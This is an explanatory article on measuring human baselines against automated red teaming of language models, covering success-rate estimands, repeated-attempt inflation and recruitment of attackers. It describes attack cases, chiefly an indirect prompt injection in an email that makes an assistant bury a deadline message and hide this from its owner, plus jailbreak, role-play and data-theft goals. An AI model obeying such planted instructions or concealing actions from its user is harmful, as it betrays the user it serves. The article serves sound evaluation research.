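# Human baselines for comparing automated and human red teaming

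## What human and automated red teaming are and why they are compared

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it to find out how it fails. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (quoted in Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). People devise the attacks in human red teaming, while a program, usually a language model or a search algorithm, devises them in automated red teaming. Red teams often combine the two. For example, people write a first set of attacks by hand, and a model then generates many more like them.

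Since at least 2022, researchers have compared automated attackers with human ones and reported which break more systems. Each comparison depends on a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people under stated conditions, against which the automated attacker is judged. Unmotivated crowdworkers given ten minutes each and specialists given three weeks and competing for a prize would both count as "human performance", but a program that beats the crowdworkers might lose badly to the specialists.

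### An email assistant with a planted instruction

Someone might ask an AI assistant with access to their mailbox to check for anything urgent. One of the messages is a marketing email in which a stranger has inserted an instruction for the assistant to mark a certain email about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the owner sees nothing wrong in the summary and misses the deadline. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario much like this one from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company.

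The stranger's trick is a prompt injection, an attack that gets a model to follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. It is indirect because the instruction is in material the assistant reads while working. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) defines a direct prompt injection as one the user types to try to override rules set by the developer or the system. A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it is meant to get the model to produce something its developer forbids, as when a mailbox owner talks the assistant into writing malware.

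People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose wishes the attacker defies. A jailbreaker works against the model's designer, usually to get content that could harm the public, while someone who writes a prompt injection works against the user. Direct injection fits this distinction awkwardly, because the user is the attacker. In measurement, it is easier to tell whether a prompt injection has worked. A program can check whether an email has been marked as read, for example, whereas deciding whether a forbidden answer is harmful enough to count as a successful jailbreak takes judgement.

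The target is the system under attack, here the assistant and any filters around it. A scenario is one fixed setting with one attack goal. In the example, the setting is the mailbox and the owner's request, and the goal is to bury the deadline email. The threat model describes what the attacker knows, controls and wants. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers controlled one fixed portion of one outside source, such as the body of the marketing email. They could also read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers acknowledge that a real stranger would know less.

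An attempt is one attack sent to the target. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether it succeeded. Most of the competition's scenarios used two judges, one of which was a program that checked whether the assistant had taken the harmful action. The other scored the assistant's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it kept the manipulation hidden from the user, and the attack passed only if every score was above 7. An attack that got the assistant to bury the deadline email would have failed if the assistant mentioned this in its summary.

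The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by a stated total, so it depends on which total is used. After the organisers removed duplicates, the competition's records held 271,588 attempts. Participants could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives a rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions gives 12.8%. The rate per scenario is 100%, because in each of the 41 scenarios at least one participant beat at least one of the 13 models. All three rates describe the same participants' attacks, but they measure different quantities, so the 3.2% is not comparable with a program's per-scenario rate.

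### From crowdworkers to trained attackers

Early red teaming of language models relied on people to write the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who produced 38,961 attacks on chatbots built by the AI company Anthropic. The workers held short, open-ended conversations in which they tried to make the assistant behave badly. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the researchers also scored the conversations with a trained model.

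A few months before that study came out, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated the process. One language model wrote questions, a target chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a model trained to recognise offensive text) labelled each reply as offensive or not. Half a million questions from a model with no special training drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. The researchers then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, and one version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But its questions were repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible.

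Perez and colleagues also made an early comparison with people. They sent the same chatbot 2,598 conversation-opening questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset, and found that a more restrained version of their trained attacker wrote questions about as difficult and as varied. The human questions were offensive much more often (36%, against at most 19% for the trained attackers), so the researchers thought that people and programs were finding different failures. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that they planned to compare the two systematically.

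Public competitions then brought in far more people. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes a competition that offered $37,500 in prizes and drew more than 2,800 participants, who sent over 600,000 prompts to three models. Most of the ten challenges had a harmless goal, such as making a translation bot print a set phrase instead of a translation, so that a program could score the attempts. Competitors solved nine of the ten within days and never solved the last, which allowed only emojis. Some teams built software to test prompts in bulk and shorten them, so even this human data includes some automation.

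Gray Swan opened its competition platform in September 2024. Its prompt injection contest ran in late 2025 and then several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model from Reflection AI. The prize money has grown from the $40,000 that Dziemian and colleagues offered to 464 participants to $300,000 for the edition that opened in October 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

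Neighbouring fields gave conflicting evidence about whether humans or automated methods would be better at attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues point out that in ordinary computer security, people use plenty of tools but the best attacks still come from human ingenuity. In research on fooling image classifiers, simple algorithms that needed little compute broke defences far more reliably than any person could. Researchers who turned to language models expected automated attacks to do as well there, but at least up to 2025, these attacks were slow, needed a lot of compute, and routinely lost to expert humans working by trial and error.

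Reinforcement learning has since become one of the main ways to build a stronger attacker. The attacker is a language model that writes a batch of candidate attacks on a scenario. Each candidate goes to the target, a judge scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make the better-scoring kinds of attack more likely. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) treats search-based methods as the other main family. These methods typically leave the attacker's weights alone and improve the attack text itself, keeping promising versions and altering them. The same paper notes that trained attackers often do poorly against targets they did not train on. Researchers have been working on that kind of narrowness. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that its developers tested on goals absent from its training.

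The largest effort so far is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained it alongside a varied population of defending models. GPT-Red earned reward for breaking the defenders, and the defenders earned reward for resisting while still finishing their original tasks. Training used computing power comparable to some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. In an early experiment with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Perez and colleagues had also seen. Training against many defenders fixed this problem.

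### What the comparisons decide

Three decisions depend on how human and automated red teaming compare: whether automation can replace human red teamers, whether a target is safe enough, and whether a new attack method is an advance.

The main argument for replacing human red teamers is that they cannot supply enough attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) announcement says that human exercises take a long time to design and run, and cannot generate attacks in the volume and variety needed to train a robust model. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that, for the same reason, models in industry and research are now commonly trained against attacks from an automated red teamer. Skilled people may also be getting scarcer. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an AI agent takes much more technical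 skill than fooling a chatbot did.

Some good reasons to hesitate about automated red teaming come from the developers of the tools. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that did not work. Wallace and colleagues, whose attacker, GPT-Red, is much stronger, still note in a footnote that people may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not produce. A success rate on a fixed list of scenarios cannot measure that ability, because the organisers have already chosen the scenarios. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues more broadly that automation should complement human judgement. It also observes that the field has no standard definition of success, and if so, "as good as a human red teamer" has no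 fixed meaning.

Deciding whether a target is safe enough raises a different problem, because a low attack success rate can mean either that the target is tough or that the attacker is weak. When Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.6, a model that had trained against GPT-Red's attacks, the success rate was below 4%. That figure alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Developers of defences have misread low rates before. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues examined were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but stronger attacks then got through most of them more than 90% of the time. Testing capable people on the same scenarios is one of the few available ways to check whether the automated attacker was any good.

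Outperforming human experts is about the most impressive result a researcher can report for a new attack method, but how impressive it is depends on which humans it was compared with. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers routinely use success rates to argue that one attack method is superior to another or one system safer than another, and argues that the rates often cannot support such conclusions. Its examples are mostly comparisons between programs. Comparisons with people have the same difficulties and several more, because people get tired, learn as they go, need to be paid and decide for themselves when to give up.

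### Where human baselines come from

The people in these studies differ enormously. A survey of manual red teaming in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) separates crowdworkers, domain experts and expert red teamers, in groups that range from under a hundred people to over a thousand. The human numbers reach a comparison by one of four routes:

- Researchers recruit people for the study and set their task, as Ganguli and colleagues did with their crowdworkers.
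- Organisers of an open competition record whatever its entrants do in pursuit of the prizes, as in the contests that Schulhoff and colleagues and Dziemian and colleagues describe.
- A platform where people practise attacks keeps logs of its users, and analysts sort the sessions afterwards into manual and automated, as Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) did in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* with a platform called Crucible.
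- Researchers reuse attacks that people wrote earlier, often for another purpose and against another target, as Perez and colleagues did.

The best-known results disagree on whether humans or automated methods succeed more often. Nasr and colleagues found that people, counted as one group, broke 100% of a set of scenarios, while an automated search broke 69%. However, Mulla and colleagues found that automated approaches had a higher success rate than manual ones (69.5% versus 47.6%), and OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and human red teamers on 13%.

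## Deciding what the comparison should measure

Nasr and colleagues' human group beat their program, while OpenAI's program beat its human red teamers. The same people and program could produce both results, because a group counted together nearly always breaks more scenarios than any one member. So before recruiting anyone, researchers should write down what they want to claim and which quantity would support it. If they wait for the results, they will have several human rates to choose from and will be tempted to pick the most flattering one.

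### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a clinical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe the people in the trial, but doctors care about future patients, so they treat them as estimates of survival rates in a much larger population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. To say that the new treatment is better, someone also has to decide that three-year survival is what matters, rather than side effects or cost.

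Suppose a medical trial compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Recruiting more patients would not help, because the two estimands, the quantities being estimated, differ. Chouldechova and colleagues say that such a comparison lacks conceptual coherence, which requires that comparing the estimands make sense as evidence for the claim. They also require measurement validity, meaning that each reported rate accurately measures its estimand. A trial could compare three-year survival in both groups and still lack validity, for instance by missing more of the deaths in one group. They write that no competent medical researcher would confuse two-year with three-year survival, but that red teaming studies often make the equivalent mistake.

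In red teaming, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand with what they call a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- The success criteria are the true standard for what counts as a failure of the target. The judge only approximates this standard.
- The goal distribution is the range of attack goals that the result should apply to, and how much weight each gets.
- The conditions are what the attacker may know, use and spend.

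Researchers also have to choose how to combine the results of single attempts into one result per goal. For the email assistant, the success criteria might require that the assistant bury the deadline email and leave it out of the summary. The goals might be everything harmful that a stranger could want from such an assistant, and the tested scenarios would be a sample of them. The conditions might let the stranger edit one email and spend an afternoon on it.

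The choice of attack goals can greatly change the measured success rate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports an average success rate of 57% across five goals against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks often got the agent to run a malicious script, but much less often got it to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. A test with more goals like running a script and fewer like the ransom attack would have given a higher average for the same attackers and target.

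Some goals do not belong in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had used to test for political misuse under OpenAI's usage policy. Only one would clearly have broken the policy if the model had complied. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category on two OpenAI models, but those rates are less alarming given how few of the requests clearly tested for a violation. A judge that makes more mistakes about one attacker than about another can also spoil a comparison.

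Giving human and automated red teamers the same test doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of children who all take the same intelligence test in a language that some of them don't speak. A person who has to attack through an interface built for a program may be at a similar disadvantage.

Human testers may also stop before they finish. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) borrows the idea of an estimand from clinical trials, where researchers have to plan for patients who abandon their treatment early. A tester who breaks six scenarios, gives up on six and never opens the other eight has a success rate of 50% if only the attempted scenarios count, or 30% if all 20 do. Researchers should decide which rate to use before they see the data.

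### Four human rates from one set of results

Suppose that five testers each attack the same ten scenarios and stop work on a scenario once they break it. The strongest tester breaks six, another breaks three, two break two each, and the last breaks one. They make 700 attempts in all, and between them they break eight different scenarios. These invented results give at least four human rates:

| Human quantity | Calculation | Result | Claim about a program that matches it |
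|---|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt rate | Successes divided by attempts | 14 of 700, or 2% | One of its attacks is as likely to work as one of theirs |
| Median individual rate | Each tester's share of scenarios broken, then the middle value | 20% | It does as well as a typical tester |
| Best individual rate | The highest of those shares | 60% | It does as well as the best tester in this group |
| Pooled human rate | Share of scenarios that at least one tester broke | 8 of 10, or 80% | It breaks as many scenarios as the whole group |

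A program that broke five of the ten scenarios would be 30 points ahead of the typical tester and 30 points behind the group.

The best individual rate and the pooled rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the most successful testers. Let x_ij be 1 if tester i breaks scenario j and 0 otherwise, with m scenarios in all. The best individual rate is max_i [(1/m) Σ_j x_ij], which is high only if a single tester breaks many of the scenarios. The pooled rate is (1/m) Σ_j [max_i x_ij], which counts every scenario that at least one tester breaks, even if a different tester breaks each one. Measures of automated attacks have the same ambiguity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attack in a set works, while others use it for the score of the single attack that works best overall.

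The pooled rate also depends heavily on group size. If 20 people each break a fifth of the scenarios, their pooled rate could be anywhere from 20%, if they all break the same ones, to 100%. The pooled rate and the best individual rate can only rise or stay level as more people join. A larger group makes the median more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. A pooled rate therefore means little unless the group size is reported with it. The best individual rate also depends partly on luck. Even among equally skilled testers, someone will score highest, and that person will probably do worse on a fresh set of scenarios.

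A mathematics contest shows how the choice can reverse a verdict. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty strong mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems in 2025. The AI model o4-mini solved 22% of the problems and the average team solved 19%, so the model won. But at least one team solved 35% of them, so the model lost. (The AI score is long out of date.)

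Epoch AI put the fair human figure between the team average and the pooled figure, at about 20–30%, a range that includes the model's own score. The average probably understated what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects. The pooled figure gave people eight chances at each problem when the model had one. The numbers are also small. The model solved five problems and the better teams about six, so one more solution would have brought it level with them.

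### Matching the rate to the claim

A company that wants to know whether a program can replace one of its testers needs the individual rate. The median is usually a better summary than the mean, which one exceptional tester can raise (to 28% in the invented example, against a median of 20%). The human estimand might be the share of email-assistant scenarios that a professional tester, chosen at random from those the company could hire, would break given four hours for each. If the program would replace a team of three, the company needs the pooled rate for teams of three, which researchers can estimate by averaging the pooled rates of every possible trio in their data.

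Deciding whether the assistant is safe to release requires a different comparison, because a better attacker may get in where the typical one fails. Knowing that a program beats the median tester therefore tells us very little about worst-case safety. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes red-teaming competitions as a way to measure how defences will hold up against real adversaries. For that purpose, the best individual rate is relevant if the worry is one skilled person working alone, and the pooled rate if many people will try or share what works.

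Even the pooled rate is only a minimum, because the attackers an assistant meets after release may be more numerous, skilled or patient than the people in the study. A safety assessment should also count the scenarios that only the program broke, whichever side broke more. The comparison matters when someone wants to use the program's low success rate as evidence that the target is hard to break. If the pooled human rate on the same scenarios is much higher, the program was too weak an attacker to support that conclusion.

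The per-attempt rate matters when attempts are risky, though it looks like the least useful of the four. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated attacks on a commercial model can run into usage limits, trigger abuse detection or get the attacker's account suspended. An attacker who expects to be caught after three attempts needs attacks that work quickly. However, human per-attempt rates are hard to interpret when people can choose how long to persist. A tester might break an easy scenario on the second attempt and then spend 60 attempts on a hard one, so the hard scenarios dominate the average.

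The program's rate has to be the same kind of rate as the human one. If researchers run the program 20 times and count a scenario as broken when any run breaks it, they get a pooled rate, which can't be meaningfully compared with the median tester's rate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to report any important differences between the human test and the AI one.

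Some claims don't need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude "existence proof" red teaming from their argument, which aims to show that a failure can happen or to find kinds of failure nobody had thought of. One reproducible attack is enough to show that an email assistant can leak a private file, whoever found it and however many attempts it took. Examples are also enough to show that people find failures a certain program misses. Researchers run into trouble when they treat the number of examples from each side as a measure of skill.

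### How repeated attempts raise a success rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where (1 − p)^K is the probability that every attempt fails.

If a person and a program both have a p of 0.02, each has a 2% chance of succeeding on any one attempt. Suppose the person makes 50 attempts at each scenario and the program makes 800. The person will succeed at least once in about 64% of scenarios, and the program in about 100%, with about one chance in ten million of failing at a given scenario. The program's success rate per scenario is higher only because it makes more attempts, since neither is better at writing attacks.

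Real attempts are rarely independent. People learn from each failure, which raises their chances of success, but they also run out of ideas, which lowers them. A person's results over 50 attempts are therefore a poor guide to how they would do over 500.

Scenarios also differ in difficulty, so putting an average p into the formula overstates the success rate after repeated attempts. Suppose that half the scenarios have a p of 0.04 and the other half cannot be broken at all. The average p is still 0.02, but after 50 attempts per scenario the attacker will have broken about 43% of them, rather than the 64% the formula gives for that average, and no number of attempts will take the rate past 50%.

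The formula's predictions can be far from published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which a strong attack got past the model 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in 100. From the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula would have predicted nearly 100%.

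Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by estimating how p varies across requests. They assume these values follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The success rate after N attempts is then roughly 1 − C·N^(−α), where C is a constant and α is small if many requests almost never succeed. The share of requests still unbroken falls much more slowly than if every request were equally hard. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They still assume that attempts at the same request are independent, which is reasonable for a program that keeps sampling at random but not for a person who is learning.

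### When one side gets more attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues found this same error in a published comparison. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their jailbreak method and 0.31 for a leading rival, GCG, against the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Their method varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, without changing the request. They sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it was a success. GCG used 500 steps to refine a string of text to add to the request, but then got only one response from the target.

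The 0.89 therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 tries works, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single try works. Even a request with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time. Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but comparing these two numbers doesn't show that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries as well, using strings from its intermediate steps.

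They then reran part of the experiment, taking 49 responses at each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% for nearly every setting, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed and gave others a slight chance where they'd had practically none. These effects roughly cancelled out in the average for a single response, but the slight chances added up over 49 responses.

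Some of a sophisticated attack's success may come from repetition. Another study gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries but sent the unmodified requests only once as a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with sampling set to be very random, and got at least one successful response for 83% of them. In the earlier study, the best of the 17 methods scored 88% on that model, and many of the others scored below 60%.

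The 83% figure is probably too high, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from the original study and some of the requests were hardly harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, did a similar experiment on the same model with 50 other requests, 100 tries each and an ordinary level of randomness. Their strictest automated judge counted none of the requests as successful after one try and 50% after 100, while an informal check by hand found about 42%. So repetition without any attack can succeed on many requests, though perhaps not 83% of them. Llama 2 is an old model, and these results don't show how current models would behave, but the measurement error would be the same with any model.

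Giving both sides the same number of attempts fixes the incoherence, but the winner may depend on which number the researchers pick. When He and colleagues allowed five calls to the target for each request, a method that refines the attack with a language model succeeded on 60.5% of requests, and one that makes random changes to the text succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, the random method was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two other methods by the fifteenth attempt. He and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts instead of reporting a single point. If a person's curve crosses a program's, the better attacker depends on how many attempts are allowed.

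Whether a program's extra attempts are unfair depends on the claim being tested. A program that makes 800 attempts while a person makes 50 is a more dangerous attacker, and a study of what attackers could do in an afternoon should let it use that speed. If the claim is that the program writes better attacks than people do, the comparison has to exclude the extra 750 attempts.

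## Recruiting the human red teamers

Whom researchers can recruit depends on the claim they want to make. Beating a group of students, for example, would be weak evidence that a program could replace a company's professional testers. For tests of general ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hardly anyone in such a sample would ever have attacked an AI system. The participants in a red teaming study usually have to represent a much smaller group, such as the testers a company could hire or the criminals who might target its customers.

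Published studies are often vague about who took part. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 38 exercises in which people did the attacking, but lists the participants' expertise for only 15 of them. Nine of those used domain experts, four used expert red teamers (one exercise used both), two used crowdworkers and one used the general public.

### Where to find attackers

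Researchers can draw on five main pools:

| Pool | Cost | Skill | Whom they can stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Around minimum wage | Mostly untrained, with unknown expertise | Ordinary users who misbehave |
| Contracted domain experts | Fees, plus the time to find, vet and brief them | Know the subject, but may never have attacked a model | Misusers with specialist knowledge |
| Professional testers | High enough that few academic groups can afford many | Practised at breaking systems, but may lack subject knowledge | Testers for hire, and skilled attackers generally |
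| Competition entrants | Prizes and hosting, often little per person | Anything from beginner to world-class | Whoever the prizes attract; the top finishers can stand for skilled, motivated attackers |
| Platform users | Hosting only | Equally mixed, and many barely try | Hobbyists and learners |

Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study documents its cheap pool of crowdworkers unusually well. Of the 324 workers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 from the freelancing site Upwork. Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, which brought their pay to at least California's minimum wage of $15. Upwork freelancers got $20 an hour. At the Mechanical Turk rates, each attack (one conversation) cost $1.50 to $1.90, so all 38,961 would have cost roughly $58,000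 to $74,000.

Paying workers by the set rewards speed, and some responded by reusing a template, repeatedly asking for insults and changing only the group and the first letter. The researchers also didn't know what expertise the workers had. A worker who got the chatbot to produce what looked like instructions for making a drug might not have known enough chemistry to tell whether they were any good.

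The 324 crowdworkers missed some kinds of attack. Anthropic staff, testing informally, got harmful answers from one type of model by asking it to play a malevolent character, but they did not find this kind of attack in the crowdworkers' data. No crowdworker asked for malicious code either, though the models had trained partly on code. A program that discovered the role-playing attack would have found something the crowdworkers missed, but that some Anthropic employees already knew.

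The group was slightly unrepresentative even of ordinary Americans. About two-thirds of the 115 who answered a survey had a college degree, roughly twice the national share.

OpenAI chooses its outside experts differently. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it starts with the open questions about a model and the threat models that testers should consider, then looks for people suited to them. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more. OpenAI can also consider age, gender, education, location and languages when choosing the mix of testers.

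In its 2023 call for members of a Red Teaming Network, OpenAI asked for people with demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, such as law, chemistry or child safety, and no conflicts of interest. Technical ability and experience with AI were optional. OpenAI paid members for the projects they joined and said that even five hours of work a year would be valuable.

These criteria are sensible for finding harms that the developer hasn't thought of, since a child safety specialist will notice things that a programmer won't, but they are a poor way to set a baseline for attacking skill. A program that gets past a model's safeguards more often than such a group has outperformed people whom OpenAI didn't choose for their skill at doing so.

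Some expert testing isn't red teaming. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an exercise in which specialists tried biological scenarios on a version of a model that answers every request. They scored how much it could help a novice. Because this version had no safeguards to defeat, their results couldn't serve as a human baseline for attacks.

Professional red teamers have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) used a team from Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially. Most members had tested at least three leading language models before release. On a standard set of harmful requests, the team succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept automated attacks to single-digit success rates.

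The same team struggled when it put 43 biosecurity questions to a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of the subject. Half an hour per question was too little, so the researchers lifted the limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. The success rate was still lower than against any of the defences in the main test. Li and colleagues suspect that the team's lack of technical biosecurity experience held it back, although the target and grading also differed from those in the main test. A baseline for biological misuse may therefore need people who know both biology and jailbreaking, or pairs who together cover both.

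Competitions reach far more people for the money. The HackAPrompt contest's prizes came to about $13 per entrant. But Nasr and colleagues warn that most attacks in an open competition may come from inexperienced people or people who flood it with submissions. Averaging over all entrants can therefore make human attackers look weaker than the skilled ones are.

### Measuring unequal skill

Red teamers differ in how many attacks they make and in how good those attacks are. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, about 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, or around 620 each, while the other roughly 270 averaged fewer than 30. An average over all the attacks therefore mostly reflects the work of those 50 people.

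The researchers estimated ability separately by fitting a linear mixed model, a kind of regression that gives each worker a score above or below the average. Some workers were particularly effective. Allowing for these differences did not significantly change the study's main results, which compared one chatbot with another. A comparison between people and a program would be more sensitive to them, because it depends directly on how good the people are.

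Suppose 100 people enter a contest. Eighty-five of them break 5% of the scenarios each, ten break 40% and five break 80%. The mean is about 12%, although nobody scored between 5% and 40%. A program that breaks 15% would score above the mean and above 85 of the entrants, but below the 15 whom a company might want to hire.

Saying that the program beat 85% of entrants only partly solves the problem. If another 100 beginners sign up and also break 5% each, the program will have beaten 92.5% of entrants without getting any better. To avoid this, researchers need evidence of skill that doesn't depend on who else took part.

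The easiest way to learn about people's experience is to ask them, and their answers are somewhat informative. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on a contest in which people could use AI to solve hacking puzzles. Of the entrants who claimed expertise in neither AI nor such puzzles, 15% finished more than one challenge, compared with 91% of those who were new to the puzzles but claimed to know AI well. Only three entrants had some experience of the puzzles but little of AI, and one of them finished more than one challenge. That group is far too small to settle whether a background in ordinary security carries over to AI, but its results are a reason not to assume that it does.

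Past results, such as prizes, confirmed vulnerability reports, or a record on a competition platform, are better evidence of a red teamer's skill than a job title. But they go out of date, because someone who was good at fooling chatbots in 2024 may not know how to attack an agent that reads email and runs code.

A screening task tests current skill directly. Every candidate gets the same few scenarios and the same time limit, and the researchers set a pass mark in advance. The main study has to use new scenarios, because luck will have helped some of the top scorers.

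Competition organisers can do the same on a larger scale with an open qualifying round, followed by a second round on fresh scenarios for those who do well. This removes people who signed up but sent only a couple of prompts, and organisers don't have to guess who was serious. The write-up should report how many people tried to qualify, since the best 20 of 2,000 are likely to be much stronger than the best 20 of 25.

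Whatever the method, researchers should publish each person's result, number of attempts and time spent. Readers can then work out the median, the top tenth or any other figure they need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets a lower minimum, which covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers found them, and anything about recruitment that could bias the sample, such as taking every expert from one research group.

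### What the Crucible study counted

Mulla and colleagues recruited no participants and instead studied users of Crucible, a free training platform run by the security company Dreadnode. Users typically try to get a language model to reveal a secret string of text. The platform checks each solution automatically, so manual and automated attacks were judged in the same way. Users could type into a chat window or send requests from their own code, for which Crucible supplied templates.

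Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Most targets ran on models that are now very old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. More users came from Singapore than from any other country, partly because the platform had hosted an official competition there.

Effort was even more uneven than among Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers. Users made a mean of 128 attempts and a median of 18, and one user made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. About 41% of users never solved anything.

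The headline success rates of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones are based on pairs of one user and one challenge. A pair counts as a success if the user ever solved that challenge. The 30 challenges had 6,627 pairs, of which 347 involved any automation. Despite some loose wording in the paper, these are not rates per session or per attempt. Rates per attempt would be far lower, since only 2% of all attempts succeeded.

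The abstract reports that 5.2% of users employed automation, but that figure is the share of pairs (347 of 6,627). Those 347 pairs could come from as few as about 40 people, roughly the number who automated their attacks on one popular challenge, or as many as 347.

A similar slip affects the number of attempts. Mulla and colleagues give an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. They counted 868 automated sessions, which at that average would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. If the averages are per pair instead, the total comes to within 100 of the recorded figure. On that reading, the results look like this:

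| | Manual only | Any automation |
|---|---|---|
| User-challenge pairs | 6,280 | 347 |
| Pairs solved | 2,992 (47.6%) | 241 (69.5%) |
| Average attempts per pair | 8.0 | 472.5 |
| Attempts for each pair solved | About 17 | About 680 |

About three-quarters of the attempts involved automation. Automated attackers solved more of the challenges they tried than manual attackers did, but they needed about 40 times as many attempts for each one they solved.

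### How the study detected automation

Mulla and colleagues inferred from the logs whether users had written a script, rather than asking them. They divided the logs into sessions wherever a user paused for more than five minutes. In the clearest cases, they counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within any minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer requests. They also labelled 159 sessions by hand.

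Mulla and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels. The most predictive feature was the number of requests, followed by the variety of IP addresses and the regularity of the timing. They used two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, to review the sessions the classifier had flagged. Claude labelled 580 as automated and GPT-4o labelled 881, so they disagreed on at least 301. The stated rule was to count a session as automated if either model labelled it that way, but the final count of 868 is lower than GPT-4o's count alone. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

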